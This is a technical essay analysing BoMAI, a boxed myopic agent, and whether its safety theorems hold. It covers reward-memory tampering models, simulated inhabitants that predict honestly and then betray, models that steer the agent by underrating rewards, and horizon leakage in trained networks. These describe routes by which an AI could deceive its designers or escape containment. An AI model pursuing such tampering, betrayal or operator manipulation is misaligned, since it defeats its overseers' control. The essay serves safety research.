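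Cohen then suggested keeping β at a safe value and making the agent smarter another way. Once the agent had enough data, the designers would exclude all world-models that did less than some minimum amount of computation per episode, then gradually raise the minimum until the agent reached human level. He thought this would be safe if a dangerous model always took longer to run than the corresponding harmless one by at least some constant factor, but he said he needed to think about it more carefully. The suggestion would shorten the wait for a useful agent, but the designers would still have to find a safe β first.

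### Why the proof gives no date

Even if the designers knew the right β, they could not calculate when the agent would become safe. The size condition can hold from the first episode, by the gambler's inequality, so any delay comes from the accuracy condition. Theorem 5 requires accuracy about the whole future, and Hutter shows that no bound on how long this takes can be based on the prior weight of the truth.

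He gives an example with two hypotheses. The first is that the data are an endless run of ones. The second, which is true, is that there are n ones and then zeros forever. A learner that initially favours the first hypothesis will be wrong about the future until the first zero appears, and n can be arbitrarily large. An operator who changed habits after a million episodes would create the same problem for BoMAI.

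The agent may also never settle on one world-model. Hutter describes a model whose predictions waver around the true ones by ever smaller amounts, so the lead can pass between it and the true model forever, even though the two become impossible to tell apart. Theorem 5 allows for this, since every model that takes the lead after the safe episode has to be benign, but the leading model can keep changing.

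### Christiano's shorter route

Christiano's argument that the agent could act on the memory model only a finite number of times would also give a long-run result, though by the trial and error that Cohen wanted to avoid. But his conclusion is only about behaviour, so it allows the agent to plan with the memory model forever, as long as the best plan in that model is to do the task. That might only be because the agent sees no promising way to tamper with the computer. Such an agent would start to misbehave as soon as a good opportunity arose. Theorem 5 excludes this case because it is about the model the agent plans with.

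Christiano thought Cohen was aiming at something stronger than the theorem established. In his view, the theorem avoided the other models that resemble the memory model only because it was about the limit.

He was right about some dangerous models, and Cohen about others. Some memory models would match the truth perfectly as long as nobody tampered with anything. If the Space Requirements Assumption holds, such a model is larger than the true one. With a suitable β, there is then a 99% chance that it never ranks first, even at the start, so the agent never acts on it. Christiano's approach would let such a model rank first and rely on its failures to remove it. But a cruder dangerous model may be smaller than the true one, in which case the penalty does not exclude it and it can rank first until the data show that it is inaccurate. For such models, Theorem 5 depends on the same process of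 elimination as Christiano's argument.

Cohen also considered covering the early period by having the mentor choose every action for a fixed number of episodes. In the version with the time penalty, the mentor could stay in control until the penalty had taken effect. But the agent would start carrying out its own plans only after the mentor stepped aside, so its model could not become accurate about those plans before then, and a longer period with the mentor would only delay this. Cohen found some reassurance in the idea that, after the mentor stepped aside but before the model was accurate, the agent "has to be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent that was wrong about some things might still be right about how to persuade its operator.

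### The episodes before the safe one

Dai asked Cohen whether there was any bound on how long the agent would take to become benign. He added that the answer might be of only academic interest if a single bad episode could lead to disaster. He thought people need either a guarantee that covers every episode or a limit on the total harm. Another commenter had pointed out that the theorem allows any finite number of harmful episodes, and that the long-run argument assumes nothing bad happens in the meantime. Dai asked whether the paper mentioned this assumption, and Cohen said he didn't think it did.

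The risk in those episodes can add up. If each of the 740,000 episodes in the example above had a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, the total risk would be about 52%. A smaller β would reduce the 1% chance that the agent never becomes safe, but it would also lengthen the wait. However, if the agent has a crude world-model for most of that time, it may be too incompetent to pose even a one-in-a-million risk per episode.

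In the conclusion of the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would probably be safe early on too. They say that eventual unambitiousness with such high probability "doesn't happen by accident", and suggest that everything about the design pushes the agent toward it throughout its life. Dai objected to this line in an earlier draft because he thought it would be misleading if a world-model containing a simulated intelligence could control the agent in the meantime. Cohen agreed that it would be misleading in that case, but did not believe such a model would get control.

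Cohen and colleagues' more concrete argument is about what the agent learns first. The agent will soon find out that it gets no more reward for an episode once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect this to happen well before the agent knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to form elaborate plans there. By the time it could be dangerous, it would already believe that plans involving the outside world earn it no reward. They call this argument "hand-waving", and add that no one had proved even long-run unambitiousness for any other algorithm for general intelligence.

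The argument works well against an agent that hopes to collect rewards after leaving the room, but it is much weaker against the memory model. That model also predicts zeros after the door opens, provided nobody changes them later, so the two models keep their relative weights however often the mentor demonstrates opening the door. Against the memory model, the informal case therefore depends on the agent staying ignorant of the outside world for long enough, and on the penalty having given the memory model a lower weight than the other model from the start.

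## Do dangerous world-models need more memory?

The safety theorem assumes that any accurate world-model that is not benign uses more space than the true one. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption. They offer an intuition and a small test to support it, but do not derive it from anything more basic, and they invite others to look for simpler assumptions that would imply it.

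Intuitively, any accurate world-model has to model the room, because the agent's data come from there, and a model that also follows the outside world during the episode needs extra memory. If the room takes 1,000 cells and the relevant part of the outside world takes 50, the operator model needs 1,000 cells and the memory model needs 1,050.

Many machines make exactly the true predictions, and some use more memory than they need. Lemma 4 holds for all the machines that predict correctly, so the fair comparison is with the one that uses the least memory.

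### A test on ten control tasks

OpenAI Gym is a collection of simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. People train reinforcement learners on them and post the results on a public leaderboard. In September 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the leaderboard to test the looser claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory.

They measured the size of an environment by its state dimension, which is how many numbers describe its state at a given moment. They measured memory by the width of the widest hidden layer in the agent's neural network, meaning the number of units in that layer. For each task, they took the neural agents that scored above the median and picked the one with the narrowest network. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels says little about the size of the environment. Several other tasks had no agent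 that qualified. Ten remained:

| Task | State dimensions | Widest layer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two columns rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Two entries look wrong, since the standard versions of Walker2d and Ant have 17 and 111 dimensions, but the correlation is still about 0.85 with the standard figures.

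It is much less clear that the widths measure what the assumption is about. The two lunar landers obey the same physics and differ only in whether the engines switch on and off or have a throttle, yet one network is twice as wide as the other. The two walking tasks have the same 24 dimensions, but the harder one adds obstacles and its network is four times as wide. Width seems to depend partly on how hard it is to act well and partly on programmers' preference for round numbers such as 64. Nobody on the leaderboard was trying to build the smallest network that would work, so even the narrowest one gives only an upper bound on the width needed.

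The networks also do a different job from BoMAI's world-models, which only make predictions. The networks choose actions or estimate how good each action is, and an agent can learn to push the cart towards the side where the pole is falling without predicting where the pole will be next.

Finally, the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room and something more, but none of the ten tasks contains another. The pendulum, for example, is not part of the lunar lander. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare an environment with one whose state space strictly contains it, but they had found no data on this. Even that experiment would not fully test the assumption, because it would measure the memory needed to model all of the larger environment, while a dangerous model may need only one fact about the outside world, such as whether someone will alter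 a memory cell.

The paper calls the evidence "preliminary" and presents it mostly to show that the assumption is testable. The evidence does show this, but it gives almost no reason to believe the assumption.

### Using the same memory twice

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Joe Collman and David Krueger objected to the time penalty because a good model of the operator already does some of the computation needed to predict the outside world.

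Krueger added that, in practice, people would want models that predict well but imperfectly, and that it might then be easier to model the outside world directly than to model the operator's picture of it. Cohen partly agreed. He said that if the operator's picture of the future were about as detailed as the model's own, a clever memory model could use one calculation for both purposes and lose little, though he still expected some waste.

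Cohen's reply is about wasted time, but the objection is stronger against a penalty on memory. A second calculation adds to the total time, but it can reuse the same memory cells once the machine erases its earlier notes. The short tape only has to be long enough for the point in the episode that needs the most memory.

Suppose that storing the state of the room takes 1,000 tape cells, and working out the operator's next reply takes another 400 for rough work. The operator model then needs 1,400 cells. Once it has the reply, the 400 cells are free. If the memory model can estimate the result of an errand with 300 cells of rough work, it can use that free space, so it also needs only 1,400 cells.

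The memory model needs only a crude estimate of what tampering with the computer would achieve, not a full simulation of the next year, which would not fit in 300 cells. As long as nobody tampers, the model can be badly wrong about the effects of tampering and still be accurate on-policy. The machine can prepare most of the estimate between episodes.

The memory model would still need some extra states for its extra rule, so it might use slightly more space than the operator model. That would satisfy the assumption, but the difference could be tiny. Adding ten states to a thousand counts as about 0.014 of a cell, which at β = 0.5 lowers the model's weight by only 1%. The prior's ordinary preference for machines with fewer states would then account for most of the difference in weight between the two models, and it could favour either one. Designers who want to use a mild β would need a much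 larger difference in space.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

Cohen paid his largest prize, $120, to Wei Dai for a different kind of dangerous model. A world-model is a program, so it can contain a simulated world with inhabitants. Cohen pictured something like Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, but with some randomness added. Intelligent life evolves there, discovers that part of its world serves as an output tape, and writes predictions of BoMAI's data on the tape.

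The inhabitants would do this to gain influence. They could predict honestly until their hypothesis ranked first, then write false predictions chosen to make BoMAI print texts that served the inhabitants' goals.

Such a program might rank first because it can be shorter than a good prediction method written out in full. Dai gave the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that solves each problem as it arises, since a list of all the solutions would be much longer. Paul Christiano made a similar argument. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down and a fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. Simulated scientists who know the laws can work out the approximation themselves, so a program that simulates these scientists may need only slightly more than n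 bits.

Cohen replied that any prediction method the simulated inhabitants discover could also be used without simulating them. A program that only predicts well should be simpler than one that predicts well and later betrays the agent. It should also be faster, which matters because the prior penalizes computation time. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a program would slow it drastically, and 97% confident that running a method inside a simulated world would at least halve its speed. Dai answered that a program could have its busiest loop built in and recover almost all of the lost speed. After Christiano showed that the draft's prior let models avoid most of the time penalty, Cohen put the chance that simulated agents would dominate the prior at perhaps one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes.

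Cohen is right that adding betrayal to any given method makes it longer. Dai and Christiano are making a different comparison. They say that the method is long when written out, but that reasoners who can find it may be short. Cohen's best answer is that "do science" is itself a short strategy, and shorter than "do science, then betray". That would settle the matter if someone could write a program that only searches for good predictions and is shorter than any program whose reasoners have other aims. Nobody in the discussion produced such a program or showed that it can't exist.

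Cohen and Hutter later returned to Christiano's argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which is about systems trained to predict what a person would do. They point out that the simulated beings cannot see the data they must predict. In Christiano's account, the beings pick a world at random from those that are important and open to exploitation, and broadcast what an observer there would see. Some of them happen to pick ours. But a hypothesis could draw from the same distribution of worlds directly, without any beings, and Cohen and Hutter claim that this is much simpler. The beings also don't shorten the description of where in the world someone records the data, since they have to pick that place by luck too. If the version with beings were simpler, people would have to believe that someone was broadcasting their own experiences to them.

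This works well if the distribution has a short description, but Dai's robot suggests that it might not. "Important and exploitable" is easy for people to understand, but a program would need an exact rule for applying it to every possible world, and describing beings who can work out the rule might take fewer bits than stating the rule itself. Cohen and Hutter give reasons to doubt this, such as how impractical the scheme would look to the beings, but they do not prove that the direct version is shorter. They also note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

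A separate argument concerns a more modest kind of agent, a subroutine that decides what a predictor should pay attention to. So far, this subroutine's actions have affected only the computation around it. A model in which they can affect only that computation fits its experience and is simpler than one that adds effects on the Earth. By Occam's razor, the subroutine should accept the simpler model and so have no reason to seize anything outside the computation. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that learn from experience, but less so about the beings in Christiano's argument, who infer from first principles that someone may be simulating them.

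Penalising memory instead of time weakens part of Cohen's case. BoMAI's two-phase machine can keep an entire civilisation on the long tape and let it think for any length of time between episodes without a memory penalty, so the slowdowns Cohen was counting on no longer matter. Before each episode, the inhabitants could write a compact predictor onto the short tape. They could load an honest predictor for a million episodes and then a dishonest one of the same size, so betrayal needn't take any extra memory.

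The argument from simplicity still holds. If two machines have short tapes of the same length, the one with fewer states uses less space and has more prior weight. So if Cohen and Hutter are right that honest prediction is simpler, and "simpler" here means fewer states, the honest machine ranks higher.

However, the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't limit the size of a model that will start making false predictions in a million episodes' time, because it only covers models that are accurate about the whole future. The theorem instead relies on data to rule out such a model, and the data are evidence against it only after it has begun to mislead the agent.

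### Steering the agent without a false prediction

Data cannot remove a model that steers the agent while correctly predicting everything that happens. Rohin Shah, another commenter, described one that gives the true reward for every text the mentor might print. For other texts, it can return any reward, as long as its prediction is correct for the text it rates highest.

Suppose the mentor's best answer earns a reward of 0.6, and a better answer that the mentor would never think of earns 0.9. A third text earns 0.7 but plants an idea that the operator will act on harmfully after leaving. Shah's model correctly predicts the rewards for the mentor's answer and the harmful text, but it predicts 0 for the better answer. BoMAI therefore prints the harmful text and receives 0.7, as predicted. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever tries the better answer, so no observation contradicts the model. Shah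 thought it plausible that such a model could rank first forever.

He added that the model could save computation by returning a blank reply and a reward of 0 for an unwanted text, instead of simulating the operator's response.

Cohen answered that the model is benign unless its choice of the highest-rated text depends on effects outside the room. If it does, the model has to work out those effects, and under the assumption about wasted computation it would be penalised for the extra work. He also noted that the time penalty counted only computation for the actions the agent takes, so skipping computation for other actions would not reduce the penalty. Shah accepted that the harmful versions fell under Cohen's assumption.

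Neither half of this reply applies well to memory. The machine can search for a harmful text between episodes, where the search adds no penalty, and during the episode it only has to recognise that text and return 0 for the others. Skipping the other texts can also save memory, because the tape has to be long enough for any text the machine handles, including texts that nobody ever prints. If the texts that need the most memory are among those it skips, Shah's model can use a shorter tape than the true model.

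In that case the penalty favors Shah's model instead of the true one. If Shah's model uses 100 fewer cells than the true model, the penalty at β = 0.5 raises its relative weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. No amount of data would reduce this advantage, and a smaller β would increase it.

A harmless model can make the same saving, so this is less alarming than it sounds. BoMAI's list contains every machine with every length of short tape, so it includes the true machine with some of its tape removed. That shortened machine works normally on texts that need little memory. On a text that needs more, it may get stuck, and by the paper's convention a stuck machine predicts blank replies and zero rewards from then on. An agent that planned with it would avoid texts that make the operator think hard, so the agent would be less capable, but it would have no reason to cause harm outside. The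 shortened machine also doesn't need to search for a harmful text, so it should have fewer states than Shah's model. Cohen's comparison between predicting and predicting with an added purpose seems to favour the harmless machine here too, though the assumption stated in the paper does not include that comparison.

### Can an approximate model be benign?

The shortened machine is a problem for the assumption even though it is harmless. A benign model's rewards must have exactly the same probabilities as some feature of the real world, for every sequence of texts. The shortened machine matches the number the operator enters for most texts, but not for the ones on which it gets stuck. No ordinary quantity in the room behaves like that, so the machine does not count as benign. If neither the agent nor the mentor prints those texts, the machine is perfectly accurate on-policy, and it uses less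 space than the true machine. The assumption is that no such model exists.

Even a machine of the same size can break the assumption. Suppose the true machine's rule table has an entry that is used only after a text that nobody prints. Changing that entry gives a second machine with the same tape, the same number of states and the same predictions about everything that happens. The assumption requires this second machine to use more space unless it is benign, and it may not be benign, because its rewards may no longer match any ordinary feature exactly.

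One solution is to allow features that are not ordinary, as the 2021 paper's broad definition does. "The operator's number, or 0 if the text is one of those on this list" is such a feature, and it depends only on the room. The shortened machine is then benign.

The memory model also counts as benign. Take the errand that has a 0.8 chance of filling the memory cells with 1s, and suppose the room contains a source of random noise. Define a feature that equals 1 if the agent has printed the errand text and the noise falls in the lowest 80% of its range, and otherwise equals the operator's number. This feature has the same probabilities as the memory model's rewards, but it depends only on what happens inside the room. A complete version would need a different chance for each text, which the definition allows. If the memory model is benign, then proving that the agent ends up with a benign model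 does not establish whether it will try to tamper with the computer.

A commenter on the draft asked a related question, whether there were features arbitrarily close to any given one. Cohen agreed but replied, "There are only finitely many short English sentences". The draft relied on features that people can describe briefly. Restoring that requirement would exclude the artificial feature, which has a separate chance for every text. It would also exclude most approximate models, because their small errors have no short description.

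A looser definition could accept a model whose rewards are close to those of a simply described feature of the room. It would have to specify how close, and for which texts. Underestimates would need the most care, since Shah's model steers only by underestimating rewards.

The assumption could also compare each dangerous model with the smallest harmless model that makes the same predictions about what actually happens, instead of with the true model. That would fit the authors' intuition better, since the dangerous model would then make the harmless model's predictions and also do something more. This change would still require a definition of "harmless" that a shortened machine can meet and the memory model cannot, and the proof of Lemma 4 would have to be adapted.

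## What a program that can be run could satisfy

Even with a better definition of "benign", nobody could run BoMAI exactly as defined. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, which chooses a chess move by searching every line of play to the end. Minimax was followed by practical programs such as AlphaZero. Some of BoMAI's steps would only take a huge amount of computation, but no computer could carry out the others, so BoMAI, unlike minimax, would not finish even with unlimited time.

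### What no computer can calculate

The list of world-models is infinite, but only finitely many could have the highest score, which is a model's starting weight times the probability it gives the data so far. Suppose one model, a simple machine, starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its score is 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. A machine with a starting weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰ can't beat it, because no probability exceeds 1. The starting weights add up to 1, so at most 2¹⁰⁵⁰ machines start with 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰ or more, which is a finite number but too many for anyone to check.

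The main difficulty is checking a single machine, because a two-phase machine can compute on its long tape between episodes without any time limit. If it never returns to read the next action, it predicts only blank replies and zero rewards. For any program, one can build a machine that runs the program between episodes and predicts a reward of 1 if the program finishes. If the program runs forever, the machine never returns, so it predicts 0. A general method for computing these predictions would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

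The long tape is locked during an episode, so it is possible to tell whether a machine is stuck in a loop. A machine with 100 states and 10 cells of short tape has about a million combinations of state, tape contents and head position. If it takes more steps than it has combinations without reading a new action or random bit, it has repeated one and will loop forever.

The earlier penalty on time avoided this problem because, given enough time, one could run every machine to the end of its budget. Penalizing memory instead improved the safety argument but made a slow calculation impossible.

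An argument in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) suggests that a cleverer design could not avoid this. Suppose a program could calculate BoMAI's predictions. An operator with a copy of the program could look up the reply to which BoMAI assigns the highest probability and always type a different one. This operator follows a fixed rule, so the resulting world is computable. If that world were on BoMAI's list, BoMAI's predictions would have to converge to the truth, but the operator contradicts them every time. So a program whose predictions converge to the truth in every world on its list must leave some computable worlds off that list.

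### Getting closer without knowing how close

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats incomputability as the main drawback of AIXI, but programs can approximate some incomputable quantities. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should at least have an anytime algorithm, a program that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. Its answers converge on the right one, though nobody can tell when they have come within a given distance of it.

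Solomonoff's prediction method passes this test, since running more programs for longer eventually brings its estimates close to the right values. Exact AIXI fails, as Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). If two actions are equally good, the program's estimates of them may keep changing order forever, and it can't confirm the tie. AIXI's endless future causes a second difficulty, which depends on how one defines long-run value. With a suitable definition, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best does have an anytime algorithm.

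BoMAI's episodes are finite, so the second difficulty doesn't arise. A program could provisionally treat every machine still calculating as stuck, and correct itself when one turns out not to be. If it also accepted near-ties, its choice of world-model for a given history should eventually stop changing.

In the meantime, the program would favour machines that finish quickly. The operator can't type the special blank reply that a stuck machine predicts, so the first real reply rules out every machine still calculating, at least temporarily. The true model has to simulate the outside world between episodes, so it would be among the last to finish. In practice, an anytime version of BoMAI would plan with other models for as long as anyone used it.

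Other work concerns agents that are part of the world they model. AIXI is harder to compute than any world it considers, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. The debate variant of BoMAI has the same flaw, because each of the two agents in the room would need a model of the other.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) favour a repair called reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are machines that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines of the same kind. The agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and it has an anytime algorithm, though it still assumes unlimited computation. They also examine a more direct repair, an agent that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations.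 That agent can fail to learn a world that echoes each action back if someone picks the actions to mislead it. It is unknown whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself.

### A small world where the assumptions hold

The theorems about learning require only countable lists of world-models and mentor policies, a prior with finite entropy, and that the lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. The lists don't have to cover every Turing machine. Finite lists of programs that always finish meet the first two conditions automatically, and an ordinary computer can update their weights. The third condition holds if the programmer writes the world as well as the lists.

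Suppose an agent in a simulated room can print either an answer or an errand in each one-step episode. The simulated operator enters a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 for an answer and 0.3 for an errand, and otherwise enters 0. After an errand, the operator leaves the room and tampers with a simulated memory cell. The agent learns from a separate, safe record of what the operator entered.

The agent's list has two world-models. The operator model has all these probabilities right. The memory model makes the same prediction for the answer but predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 for the errand, because of the tampering. The mentor always prints the answer, and the agent knows this.

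In this example, the operator model uses 20 units of space, the memory model uses 24, and nothing else affects the prior. At β = 0.5, the operator model starts with 16 times the memory model's weight. The agent prints the answer every time and never tries the errand. Both models predict the result equally well, so the odds stay at 16 to 1. With η = 1, the bound on the sum of squared probabilities of asking for help is about 0.24, but it is extremely large for a realistic agent.

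The designers of this world can check by hand which model is dangerous and how small β has to be, which here means any value below 1. They could use such a program to test whether they had coded the algorithm correctly, but it would provide no evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption, because they decide how much space each model uses.

### When the truth is missing from the list

No such list could contain our world. Cohen and colleagues say that the Prior Support Assumption makes BoMAI simulate the entire world alongside many rival models, which a real agent would have to do on a computer inside that world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as a computation that also runs the agent. An exact model could leave out anything that never affects the operator, but an operator's replies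 can depend on almost anything they have read or heard.

If the true environment is not on the agent's list of models, its prior weight is zero and none of the five theorems applies. The bound on requests for help divides by that weight, and Hutter's convergence result requires it to be positive.

Statisticians call this misspecification. According to *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, in well-behaved cases the posterior gathers around the models closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that BoMAI uses for information gain. That may be good enough for a forecaster. But BoMAI's data depend on its own actions, so the evidence favours the model that is closest on the texts the agent prints, and that model may be badly wrong about other texts.

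Changing a few numbers in the toy world shows how much this matters. The operator now rewards an answer with probability 0.7, while the operator model still predicts 0.8 and the memory model predicts 0.72. Both models' predictions about the errand are unchanged.

Each answer now gives about 0.027 nats of evidence for the memory model on average, so after about 100 episodes the model overcomes its 16-to-1 handicap. The agent then prints the errand, expecting to earn 0.9. Errands actually earn 0.3 on average, which is strong evidence against the memory model, so the agent soon goes back to giving answers. These answers again build up evidence for the memory model, so the agent never stops printing the errand for good. In the long run it does so in about one episode in 39.

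A smaller β only postpones the first attempt. At β = 0.1 the handicap is 10,000 to 1, and the memory model overcomes it in about 340 episodes. Christiano's argument that the agent could act on a false model only finitely often also fails, because it requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, so that it gains weight after each mistake.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014) analyse learners of this kind, who apply Bayes' rule to the results of their own choices but whose hypotheses don't include the truth. If their behaviour settles down, each choice is optimal under a hypothesis that best fits the data those choices produce. But it may not settle down. Esponda and Pouzo cite earlier work by Yaw Nyarko on a monopolist who wrongly believes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, which shows that, in a special case, no single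 price is a steady state. They also note that beliefs can stay wrong even if people keep experimenting, so BoMAI could not count on its mentor to correct its beliefs.

Even a learner that only watches can end up predicting worse than the best model available to it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data for which the best prediction was always zero. About half the points were exactly zero and the rest were scattered around it, but every model on the list assumed equal scatter everywhere. The simplest model made the right predictions and had substantial prior weight, but as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models that predicted badly. This is worrying for a design that relies on its prior to keep complicated models from ranking first.

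Their remedy is to give each piece of evidence less than full weight, about 0.4 in one experiment. It worked well on their data. In the toy world, however, what happens over the first 100 episodes would take about 250, and the long-run rate of one errand in 39 would not change.

*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* describes related failures, including failures of MDL, the family of methods that includes BoMAI's choice of a single model. It acknowledges the defence that "Bayesian inference has never been designed to work under misspecification", but replies that people use it that way all the time.

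### Could the best affordable model stand in for the truth?

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen gave an informal reason, labelled "Epistemic status: shady", not to worry that BoMAI might take extremely long to consider the true environment. If the designers allow only world-models that use at most k steps of computation per time step, one of those models will come closest to the true probabilities. Cohen's intuition was that, for an agent with the same limit, this model's predictions might as well be the true probabilities. The safety theorems should then hold with this model treated as the true environment.

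Such an agent would become benign much sooner but end up less intelligent. Cohen expected it to be intelligent enough for practical purposes once the budget exceeded that of a human brain. He added that if his reasoning failed, a safe β would leave BoMAI useless rather than dangerous.

Cohen did not prove any of this, and he was writing about the earlier design with the time penalty. The gambler's argument from the safety proof shows the difficulty a proof would face. That argument works because a rival model's relative weight is never expected to grow when the data come from the true model.

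Suppose the operator model stands in for the truth in the modified toy world. After an answer, a reward of 1 multiplies the memory model's weight relative to the operator model by 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.28/0.2 = 1.4. If 80% of answers earned a reward, as the operator model predicts, the average factor would be exactly 1. In fact 70% do, so the average factor is 1.05, and the relative weight rises on average instead of staying constant.

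It is also unclear which model counts as closest to the truth, because the memory model is closer on answers and the operator model is closer on errands. Cohen's fallback doesn't help either, because no β in this world is safe.

Even with the truth missing from its list, the agent would be protected if the list included a third model that predicts 0.72 for the answer and 0.3 for the errand and uses 20 units of space. This model makes the same predictions as the memory model about every answer, so at β = 0.5 its weight stays 16 times as large as the memory model's. The memory model then never ranks first, and the agent never prints the errand.

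For every dangerous model on the agent's list, the list would also need a harmless one that uses less space and makes the same predictions about whatever the agent actually does. This is a more promising basis for a runnable agent than hoping the list includes the true world. Nobody knows whether a realistic list would meet this condition, and the doubts about reused memory and tiny differences in size apply here too.

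### Shortcuts in search and planning

A practical program would also have to search for good models instead of checking the whole list, and the search could undo this protection. The penalty on memory can rank only the models the program has found, so the errands will resume if it finds the memory model but misses its harmless twin.

Dropping world-models would not remove the ambiguity about reward. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) directly predicts its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, but the past rewards it learns from are just as ambiguous.

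Planning is easier in principle. Leike and Hutter's results imply that an ordinary program can find a near-optimal plan in a known, computable environment, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible texts and two possible rewards, each extra step multiplies the number of possible courses of the episode by 4. At a billion courses per second, exhaustive search takes about a millisecond for ten steps, 18 minutes for twenty and 36 years for thirty.

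An imperfect planner weakens the theorems only to a limited extent. If its plan is always within 0.1 of the best by the world-model's estimate, the agent's expected reward ends up at most about 0.1 below the mentor's. Overlooking some good plans also doesn't give the agent a use for outside power, since a benign world-model still scores every plan the planner considers.

Cohen was more concerned that approximations might "break benignity", most plausibly by giving "optimization daemons" a new way to arise in the planner. These are processes inside a program that come to pursue goals of their own. One could develop in a tree search that learns from experience which branches to explore. The daemon could then steer the agent by leaving out plans, much as Rohin Shah's model steers it by underrating them.

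Cohen was content to put off research on this. Theorem 5 would still hold with a different planner, because its proof covers every policy. But the theorem shows only that the world-model becomes benign, not that the planner chooses plans for the reward the world-model predicts.

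## What a trained neural network could satisfy

Today's most capable AI agents are neural networks, which usually have neither a list of world-models nor a separate planner. A network is a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In gradient descent, the training program runs the network, measures how well it did and nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the result. After many rounds the network performs well, but nobody has written down how.

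Limiting an agent's aims to the current episode is harder when the agent is a trained neural network. BoMAI's designers wrote its planner to maximise only the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. Developers can confine a network's training signal to one episode, but the network may learn any aim that earns reward in that episode, including one that extends beyond it.

### How far the training signal reaches

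On paper, much current training resembles BoMAI's setup. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual training for language agents, which act by writing text such as computer commands. The reward arrives only at the end of each episode, and the discount factor is typically 1. Training multiplies a reward by this factor for each step of delay, so a factor of 1 gives an action full credit for a reward that arrives much later in the same episode, whereas a factor of 0 would give it credit only for the immediate reward.

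Developers can also extend credit across episodes on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces a method in which an agent attempts the same task several times, and an action in an early attempt gets credit for rewards in later ones. Suppose an action earns nothing in the first attempt but uncovers a clue that raises the reward in each of the next two attempts from 0 to 1. The action gets a credit of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if the cross-episode discount is 0.9, and none if the discount is 0. The method is meant to teach agents to explore, which is the mentor's job in BoMAI, but it gives up the short horizon that BoMAI's safety argument requires.

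Developers who want a short horizon can be wrong about where it ends. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is whatever the developers have decided to call an episode, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actually pushes the network to optimise. The usual way of training a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, also favours calculations at one token that help the network predict later ones. The incentivized episode is therefore longer than one token, even if developers think of each token as an episode.

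### Sacrificing reward for a later episode

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests of whether a learner stays within its intended horizon. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
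| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step but lowers it by 1 at the next. If every step is an episode, a myopic agent should always defect, even though that yields −0.5 per step and always cooperating yields 0. BoMAI would face a similar choice if it could give up some reward today to have its operator bribe the next shift.

A plain learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learners' settings by training many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replacing the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. Each learner was as myopic as before and the rewards were the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. The program copied learners that had been cooperating because they were earning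 more when it compared them.

This happened even when the program compared the learners after every step. According to the researchers, this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it benefits from its earlier choice.

Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any such selection. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly cooperated just after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected just after defecting, which earns −0.5, so its estimates for the two actions were about equal. Carlsmith reprints results from five other runs, in which two agents ended up cooperating almost 90% of the time.

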